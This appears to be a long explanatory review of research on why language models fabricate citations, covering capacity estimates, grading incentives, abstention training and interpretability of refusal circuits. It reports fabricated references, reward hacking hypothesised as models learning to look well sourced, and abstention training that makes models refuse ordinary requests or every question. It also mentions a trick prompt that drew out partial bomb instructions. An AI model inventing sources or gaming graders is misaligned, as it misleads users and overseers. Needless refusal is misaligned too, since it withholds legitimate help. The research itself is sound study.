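With ideal training, a model with about 11 billion parameters could store 100 million references of 200 bits each. The rough estimate below breaks down the 200 bits and also covers less favourable training. It assumes 300 million scholarly works, about as many as the largest databases contain.

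| Part of the record | Assumed bits |
|---|---|
| Title (ten words, 10 bits each) | 100 |
| Authors (four names, 15 bits each) | 60 |
| Journal and year | 10 |
| Volume, issue and pages | 18 |
| The part of the DOI that doesn't follow from the rest | 12 |
| Total | 200 |

These are assumptions, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For comparison, Li estimates that a founding year anywhere in the past five centuries carries about 9 bits. A publication year carries fewer, because most papers are recent and the topic narrows the range further.

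Together, the records would contain 300 million × 200 = 60 billion bits. The number of parameters needed to store them depends on how efficiently a model learns. Li cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The other rates in the table come from the experiments with synthetic biographies in *Physics of Language Models*.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
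|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 17 billion |
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 30 billion |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 60 billion |
| Each fact seen 100 times, with seven times as much useless text | 0.05 | 1.2 trillion |

At 2 bits per parameter, all the references would take up about 2% of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, or 75% in the worst case in the table. Even 75% may be optimistic, since most papers appear far fewer than 100 times. However, adding a marker to the useful text reduced the loss from useless text from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The distinctive format of reference lists might also help, though nobody seems to have tested this.

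Recognising references would take much less memory than reproducing them. At 10 bits per work, a model would need 3 billion bits, which 1.5 billion parameters could store at 2 bits each. It would still accept about 0.1% of false references. A model could therefore have enough memory to recognise nearly every real reference but too little to write most of them out.

Guo and Li's theorem fits references best of the three because it allows for errors on facts that a model has seen many times. It also fits the effect of model size. The largest version of Llama 3.1 can recall papers with fewer citations than the smallest version can, although both presumably trained on much the same text. The share of facts seen only once would be about the same for both, so that share can't explain the difference.

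But the memory in Guo and Li's theorem is the amount a model devotes to a set of facts, which may be much less than its capacity. They argue that this amount is "very small" for bibliographic entries, because training first favours patterns that improve many predictions, such as grammar. The capacity estimate also suggests that the largest models are limited more by how rarely facts are repeated in training than by a lack of space. None of the three theorems describes how training determines what a model stores.

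## What post-training and requests for sources add

No theorem prevents a model from responding that it can't recall a reference. Whether it does depends on its post-training and on what the user asks for.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

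guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, beats an honest refusal.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess is worth

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points make guessing worthwhile above 50%, 75% and 90% confidence. A model that is 60% sure of a journal's name should therefore give it when errors cost 1 point (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2) but decline when they cost 3 (0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6).

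Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up details.

Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that reduces invention can appear to make a model worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. The table compares this method with ordinary answering, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

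| Model | Correct, ordinary | Correct, with method | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method removed between a third and more than two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

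Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and decline elsewhere. The models responded to stated penalties, but too little. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt mentioned the penalty. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four models scored below zero under ordinary answering, so they would have done better by declining every question.

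This is good evidence that models guess too readily and that scoring them on accuracy discourages fixing this. It doesn't show that grading caused the guessing, because the experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but not the training. The questions also didn't ask for references.

### From base model to assistant

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared copies of the same models saved at different stages of training to find out when models start fabricating references. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Inventing sources would be an example if training favoured answers that look well sourced and nobody checked the sources. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

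The study has 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works, 100 about obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 about works that don't exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for each invented title and rejected any that resembled a real one.

The questions were put to three open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each was tested at four stages of training, as a base model, after *supervised fine-tuning* (training on example answers), after training on preferences between answers, and in its final form. Each of these twelve versions answered every question with four different prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and an answer without citations counted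 as clean.

For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Most of the rise came at the first stage, training on examples. Across all questions, the odds of a fabrication were 10 times those of the base models after that stage and 17 times after the next, training on preferences. The last stage after these did not raise the odds further.

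Base models seldom cite anything, so their low rates don't show that they are careful. A base model may respond to a question by repeating it or by writing something else. The table covers all questions and prompts, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model and stage | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabricated share of answers with a citation |
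|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| after examples | 61.5% | 35.6% | 58% |
| final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| after examples | 66.6% | 28.5% | 43% |
| final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| after examples | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |

In two of the three models, answers with citations were about as likely to contain a fabrication before post-training as after it. Post-training mainly made these models cite far more often. The comparison is rough, because a base model may cite on a different mix of questions, but it suggests that the base models were already prone to fabricate when they cited something. Only the smaller Llama model both cited more often and became clearly more likely to fabricate when it did.

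The absolute rates are uncertain. A language model with web search labelled most of the citations. Naboulsi alone checked a sample by hand and found that about one in five of the sampled citations the model had labelled fabricated were real. The tested models are also small or old by current standards, so the rates don't apply to frontier models.

### Examples that go beyond what the model knows

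Training on example answers could encourage a model to invent references because the people or models that write the answers have information the base model lacks. If an answer contains a reference that the base model hasn't stored, the model learns to write a reference when it has none to recall.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on factual claims in general. The researchers split example answers written by volunteers into single claims. For each claim, they wrote five questions and had a base model, Qwen3 4B, answer each question twice. They counted a claim as already known to the model if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradictory one.

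They then trained three copies of the model on the same prompts, changing only which claims that required knowledge they kept in the answers. Each training set had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. After training, each copy wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims in the others |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
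| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three copies had the same number of refusals in their training data, but only the one trained on known claims learned to decline often. Halving the number of unknown claims did not reduce the harm. Answers in the last group contained fewer claims, which is a small flaw in the design, but that can't easily explain a difference between 214 refusals and 4.

Training a model to decline can also make it give fewer useful answers. In the main experiment, which removed unknown claims from the examples, the share of supported claims in the biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The trained model refused almost exclusively where the ordinary version had invented things. On other tests, however, it also refused some questions about well-known subjects and 30 of 541 general instructions, mostly requests for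 creative writing.

Fine-tuning may also damage what a model already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model that an invented city, "Bergadena", is in Greece. The model then made errors about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect. New facts seem to interfere with old ones when the names are similar, much as similar references can merge. A new citation in the fine-tuning examples might likewise disrupt what the model remembers about related papers, though this experiment didn't include citations.

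Later stages of post-training can reverse some of the harm. Becker and colleagues also tested the published stages of OLMo 3, a successor to one of Naboulsi's models. It declined 9 of the 500 biographies after training on examples, 200 after training on preferences, and 229 in its final form, while the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. Naboulsi, however, found more fabrication after the preference stage of OLMo 2. The two studies used different tasks and different models, and either could explain the contrast, but the OLMo 3 results show that post-training doesn't have to increase fabrication at every stage.

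### What a request for citations does

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. In post-trained models, adding a request for at least two academic citations in standard format to the bare question raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%.

People who ask for citations might get longer answers, which have more room for citations. To test this, Naboulsi used a third prompt that asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources. That prompt raised the rate by only about 11 points, compared with nearly 40 for the request for citations.

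The size of the effect, but not its direction, depends on a correction. The registered plan accepted a citation as real whenever the databases appeared to confirm it. Naboulsi checked 20 such citations by hand and found that 8 were fabricated, so the language model re-examined another 6,852. Without that correction, the request for citations raises the rate from 31.7% to 57.2%, and its lead over the request for length shrinks from 28 points to 13.

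The fourth prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing at a source. The table shows the share of answers with a fabricated citation for all twelve models together, including the base models.

| Works asked about | Question alone | Citations requested | Longer answer requested | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
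| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Non-existent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

Asking for citations did the most harm on questions about well-known works, which should be the easiest for a model, probably because the request required at least two citations. A model may recall the famous paper correctly but still have to find a second, and the answer fails if that one is fabricated.

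A single sentence in the prompt allowing models to express uncertainty cut fabrication by about three quarters for non-existent and obscure works, but by less than a third for well-known ones. If the sentence had only made models cite less overall, the three rates should have fallen by similar proportions. The models therefore seem to have had some information about which works they could cite reliably, and to have used it only when the prompt allowed uncertainty. The effect varied considerably between models.

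The request for citations had the opposite effect on base models. Their rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, as they mostly stopped citing altogether. After seeing the first results, Naboulsi added three more models from the original plan. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, was released as a base model, but its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model's. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The model's original training data may already have contained many instructions with answers, in which case "base model" would be a misleading label.

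### A failed prediction and a simple scorer

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply for obscure works, reasoning that a model is most likely to invent a source when a real one exists but the model probably can't recall it. If models fabricate only because they lack knowledge, they should treat obscure and non-existent works alike, but they might treat them differently if training favours answers that look sourced.

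The prediction failed. Fabrication rose about as steeply for obscure works as for well-known ones. With only twelve of the 23 planned models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so this result alone meant little. With fifteen models the chance rose to 83%, and the estimate moved slightly in the wrong direction. (Both figures are lower under the stricter threshold that Naboulsi had registered for multiple tests.)

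This counts against the version of the reward hypothesis in which models learn to fabricate selectively, where they are least likely to be caught. It counts less against a version in which models are rewarded for citing anything at all, because that reward would raise fabrication everywhere, as Naboulsi observed.

In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether such a crude reward would favour the post-trained models. The test used a scorer based on only four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, and whether the author names and the venues looked plausible. The scorer had no information about whether the works existed. It was trained on answers by the Llama models and then used to compare 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from the final model. It scored the final model's answer higher in 86% of the pairs.

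Almost all of this preference arose because the scorer favored answers with more citations. The final model averaged 1.31 citations per answer and the base model 0.09. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, 856 were ties, and counting each tie as half gives a preference of only 52%. There is little sign that convincing details influenced the scores.

The experiment shows that a careless grader could favour fabrication, but not that any developer used one. Naboulsi built the scorer, and the reward models that companies train may weigh citations differently or check them.

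### Weighing the explanations

Missing knowledge must be part of any explanation, because a model that had stored the right reference could give it. It also fits the fabrication rates for the bare question, which were lowest for well-known works and highest for non-existent ones. But a request for citations doesn't change what the model knows, so missing knowledge can't explain why the model fabricates twice as often when someone makes one.

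Rewarded appearance could explain that, along with the broad rise during post-training. The timing fits this explanation poorly, however, because most of the rise happened during training on examples, where a model imitates answers and is not rewarded for pleasing anyone. The model could still have picked up a preference for citations from the examples if the people or models who wrote them favoured well-sourced answers. Training on preferences raised the rate further, and a direct reward for citing could have acted at that stage.

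Instruction-following is the simplest explanation for most of the results. Post-training teaches a model to do what the prompt asks, so when the prompt asks for two citations and the model has stored only one, it supplies the other by pattern completion. This explains why the rise starts with the first stage, why it affects all kinds of works, and why base models, which don't follow instructions reliably, hardly respond. It doesn't explain why the models complied with a request they couldn't fulfil instead of saying so. The study by Becker and colleagues offers an answer, which is that examples full of claims unknown to the model teach it to answer even when it lacks the knowledge.

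These explanations can all be true at once. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that an experiment that changes the reward during training is still missing. Such an experiment could take a model already trained to follow instructions and train three copies of it on the same prompts. The first copy would be rewarded for every citation, real or not. The second would be rewarded only for citations that exist and penalized for invented ones. Citations would not affect the third copy's reward.

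If rewarding answers for how they look increases fabrication, the first copy should fabricate more than the third, even when both follow other instructions equally well. If following instructions is enough to explain the fabrication, the two should fabricate at similar rates when asked for sources. If missing knowledge is the only cause, the second copy should fabricate no less often than the others on works it hasn't stored.

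### Training models to decline

Researchers have already changed the reward in this way for ordinary factual questions. Usually, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" scores the same as an error, so training doesn't favor it over a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) found that such a reward quickly drove refusals to nearly zero, while a three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error preserved them. This is the most direct support for the grading argument because the experiment changed the reward itself.

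Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for declining, r, while keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p), so a model should answer only if

p > (1 + r)/2

Researchers trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers.

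| Reward for declining | Answer only above | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The results follow the formula closely. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a reward of −0.5 for declining, declining never scores better on average than guessing, and neither model declined. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right. With a reward of 0.3, it would have needed 65% confidence to answer, and it stopped answering entirely.

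Qwen did better. With a reward of 0.3, it got 82% of the questions it answered right, up from 67.5% of all questions before training, so it must have declined more often where it would have been wrong. But its correct answers fell by about 20 percentage points, while its errors fell by about 22. The test had only around 100 questions, so these percentages could be off by several points.

The reward alone failed on open-ended mathematics problems because Granite initially almost never said "I don't know", and training can't reinforce an answer that never occurs. Jha and colleagues first had to train it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With that training and a reward of −0.5, it declined 39% of the problems. Requests for references are also open-ended, so a model that always supplies one may need the same preparation.

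Granite's collapse on the medical questions is an example of a general danger that *KARL* (2026) calls the "abstention trap". Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, so "I don't know" is often the best answer in its group. The model learns to give that answer every time. All the answers in a group then score the same, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid the trap by adjusting the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search, estimates the chance p that the model answers a question correctly and sets the basic reward for declining at 1 − p. Declining is then the better choice only for questions the model would usually get wrong. A further adjustment discourages the agent from declining too often overall. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward during training using the model's own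 set of answers to each question. It beat a fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets without lowering accuracy. This is a modest advantage, since two equally good methods would each win about half.

None of these experiments trained a model on references, although references would suit the method well because a program could look up each citation and set the reward without a human grader. The reward would need careful design. Databases omit some real but obscure works, and a model rewarded only for citing things that exist could learn to cite the same famous papers even when they were irrelevant.

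## How a model decides whether it knows the answer

A model that has learned to decline questions needs some internal basis for deciding which ones to answer. Studies of models' internal activity suggest that one mechanism recalls facts and a separate one permits or blocks an answer, largely according to whether the name in the question is familiar. A model can therefore recognise an author and answer without having recalled any of that author's papers.

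### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), recall facts. For each model, they used about 1,200 unfinished statements that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each statement gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (who owns it), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple).

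Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, so the researchers blocked it to find out what a prediction depended on. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the right word fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore receives the relation first and then information about the subject.

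By that point, the subject's hidden state contains much more than a name. Geva and colleagues treated the hidden state at the subject's last token as if it were the model's final hidden state, and listed the 50 tokens it would make most likely. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Excluding common words, the share of listed tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's token vectors before the first layer gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so the layers must have added most of the attributes. The researchers switched off different parts of the layers and found that the early feed-forward layers contributed most.

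Recall in these models takes three steps. Early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token and add many stored attributes there. The relation passes to the last token of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then uses the relation to pick one of those attributes. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, so the models must also retrieve answers in other ways.

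Models also differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that GPT-type models store facts in early feed-forward layers, but finds that Qwen-type models store them more in the attention layers.

If citations work the same way, the subject might be a paper's title and the relation might be where it was published. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their results don't show what happens when the title is unfamiliar. Presumably the same three steps still run. An invented title about neural networks would pick up attributes typical of papers on neural networks, attention would extract a typical conference, and none of the steps would stop the model from writing it down.

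### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism that stops a model from making up an answer. They did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they also traced the year in the *Polymer* citation. They asked the model about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. Given plain text ending in "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When they used the dialogue format from the assistant's post-training to ask which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

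In the dialogue, features related to sport still made the name of a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features typically respond when the assistant corrects a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. They receive input directly from features that respond to the dialogue format itself, which suggests that they are active for any question to the assistant unless something suppresses them. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens them further and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

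When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known entities and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive. On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about the name suppresses the refusal, so it doesn't have to detect that it lacks knowledge of him.

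The researchers tested the account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, seemingly at random. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that such interventions made it claim "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". (The prompt asked for a one-word answer.)

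Some results didn't fit this explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features should have pushed the model towards declining the question about Jordan, but it still answered. The features for Jordan may have been strong enough to prevail, or the "unknown name" features may matter less than the circuit implies. Lindsey and colleagues also had to push features far beyond their ordinary levels to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

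Their method also limits what they could find. It traces features through a simplified copy of the model that reuses the original's attention patterns, so it can't explain how those patterns arise. It gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The interventions are better evidence than the traced circuit because they changed what the real model wrote.

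### The Karpathy citation

The same study includes a corrupted reference. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it.

When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined to answer. It wrote that it could not confidently name a specific paper without verifying the information.

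The circuit for Batson resembled the one for Batkin. The "can't answer" features were active, with input from the dialogue format and from two features that seem to represent unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active. When the researchers activated those features, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model made up an answer. The effect grew as they increased the activation.

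In the question about Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any intervention. They were weaker than for Jordan, but they still suppressed the features that would have led the model to decline. When the researchers substantially suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features grew stronger, and the model eventually declined.

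The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal even though the model had not recalled any of his papers. It then named the ImageNet paper, which was a plausible answer because Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is among the best known in that field.

Anthropic's summary describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit this example, because the model had evidently stored Karpathy's field and had enough information to make a good guess, but apparently not to answer correctly. It may also have stored one of his widely cited papers, such as the one on generating descriptions of images, and failed to retrieve it from his name. The experiment provides stronger evidence about what switched off the refusal than about what the model had stored.

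Lindsey and colleagues doubt this is self-knowledge in any deep sense. The model may only be using the names in the question to guess whether it can answer. They leave open how the model determines whether it knows an answer, and suggest the circuits for this may be separate from those that compute the answer. They also think more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for judging their own knowledge.

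Familiarity is usually a reasonable guide, because names that occur often in the training data tend to come with many stored facts. It works badly when the name is much more familiar than the detail requested. This often happens with citations, since a model may recognise a famous title but not recall the page numbers. The familiar title could then switch off the refusal for the whole reference, and the model would fill in the page numbers by pattern completion.

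A request for papers on a topic is even harder for such a mechanism to handle. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, the prompt contained a familiar marketing term and no unfamiliar author, so nothing in it would activate features for unknown names. The doubtful names and titles appeared only after the model had begun to answer. Nobody has traced a circuit for this kind of request, but this account would explain why a model that declines questions about obscure people still invents references.

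Another case in the Anthropic study suggests that a model has difficulty stopping partway through an answer. A trick prompt led the model to begin describing how to make a bomb, and it refused only after it had completed a sentence. Starting a new sentence seems to have helped it refuse. A citation contains few sentence breaks, so a model that has written a doubtful surname may continue to the title. This is a guess, because the bomb prompt was very different from a request for a citation.

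### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

The Anthropic circuits come from a handful of prompts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features using many more names. They asked the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some labels must be wrong, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model can guess a fact about something it doesn't know.

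To find features, they used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Here x is the hidden state, each d is a direction, b is a constant, and each a measures how strongly its direction is active. Most of the a's are zero, which makes it easier to tell what each direction responds to.

The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each name. They scored each direction by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones, and reversed the subtraction to find directions for unknown names. To find general directions, they took each direction's lowest score across the four types of names and chose the directions where this was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers.

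A small change to a name can change which of the two resulting features responds. One responds to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The other responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tried 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown names were active more often on these songs, and the features for known names less often.

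They then *steered* the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

new x = x + αd

Researchers asked the assistant version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it ordinarily declined to answer. Adding the feature for unknown names made it decline almost all of them, across all four types of names. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the unaltered model declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when this feature was added.

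The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the direction for unknown names, and refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence than the steering because it removes a signal the model normally produces, whereas the steering added vectors about twice as large as the hidden state. The researchers also steered with random features as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

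The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, which nobody had trained to decline anything, but the features also affected refusals in the assistant. Google had included examples of refusals in Gemma 2's post-training so that the model would make things up less often. The ability to recognize names therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, and post-training seems to connect it to refusal.

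Whether a model recognizes a name also affects its recall of facts about that name. Gemma 2 recalls facts much as GPT-2 does, with early attention combining the parts of a name and later attention extracting the requested attribute. Ferrando and colleagues found that the later attention concentrates more on known names than on unknown ones. Adding the feature for unknown names weakened this attention even for known names. The same feature can therefore both promote a refusal and make the fact harder to retrieve.

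The model made poor use of this information when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the two features shifted these answers in the expected directions, though only slightly for unknown names.

A model can also recognise a name without having the right answer. In a separate test on Gemma 2B, an older model, the researchers left out all refusals and looked for features that predict, before the model starts to write, whether its answer will be correct. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.73, which is clearly better than guessing, but a model that relied on it would still make many mistakes. The feature also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain things, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

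### Recognition without refusal

A model can separate familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly and still hardly ever decline to answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish. The prompt asked who or what the name was and requested a one-sentence answer.

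Brzezinka trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For athletes, the table gives the probe's AUROC for separating famous from invented names. It also gives the number of famous athletes for whom all five of the model's answers were correct, judged by a strict standard and by a more lenient one.

| Bielik model | Probe AUROC | Correct, strict (of 42) | Correct, lenient (of 42) |
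|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model's hidden states separated the names as well as the largest model's did, but the small models often invented achievements. One credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. The strict standard overstates the problem, because some answers failed it after a length limit cut them short.

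A probe can look better than it is when a researcher tries every layer and reports the best one. Brzezinka measured this effect by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search. In 95% of these trials, the best layer's AUROC was no higher than about 0.74, far below the real results. Name length was also a weak clue, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68.

The probes separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well (AUROC of 0.998 or higher), so they weren't relying only on oddities in the invented names. But they also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, though the models should have almost no information about either. Part of the signal may therefore come from the spelling of the invented names, or from slight familiarity with the obscure ones.

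Brzezinka collected five answers from every model to each question about athletes, for a total of 42 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,520 answers. Two were refusals, both from the largest model, and one was hedged. Two thirds of the questions were about obscure or non-existent athletes, so the models made at least 1,677 confident statements about people they had little or no information on.

The probes were much less reliable at predicting which famous athletes the models would get right. In the largest model, the AUROC was 0.93 under the lenient standard, but the model gave wrong answers for only nine of the athletes. In the smallest, it was 0.58 in the most balanced comparison, which was no better than chance. Brzezinka treats the result as mostly negative. A model can have a strong signal that a name is familiar without an equally strong signal that its answer will be true.

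Familiarity also comes in degrees. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up with twelve models and 1,440 names, compared probe scores with how often people viewed each name's Polish Wikipedia page. In models adapted to Polish, the average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57. Two of these were general models that their developers trained further on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The signal seems to reflect how much text about a name a model was trained on, as one would expect if repetition builds familiarity as well as recall.

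Of the four models whose answers Brzezinka examined in the follow-up, only Google's Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Qwen3-14B, the Polish model PLLuM-12B and the largest Bielik model each gave 1,600 answers and never refused. The prompt can't fully explain why these three never refused, because Gemma-4 received it too.

Gemma-4's refusals didn't depend only on what it knew either. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for cities. Of the 149 real people and places it answered about, it was right most of the time for just 13. Its post-training may have made it cautious about biographies in particular. If so, a model could learn to decline questions about unknown people and still invent papers.

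Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4 along a direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar athletes. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Steering along random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

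This result closely matches those from Gemma 2, but it has similar limits. Brzezinka steered only one model, intervened on every token, and used the same 42 athletes per group to find the direction and to test it. The experiment shows that this direction can control refusals, but it doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction to decide whether to answer.

A different direction in a later layer of Gemma-4 also affected refusals. Pushing against it cut refusals for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing the other way did not change refusals for famous ones. The earlier direction may represent familiarity, and the later one may represent the decision to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds a related division. Refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety share a commitment to refuse, and features specific to each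 emerge sharply in the final layers.

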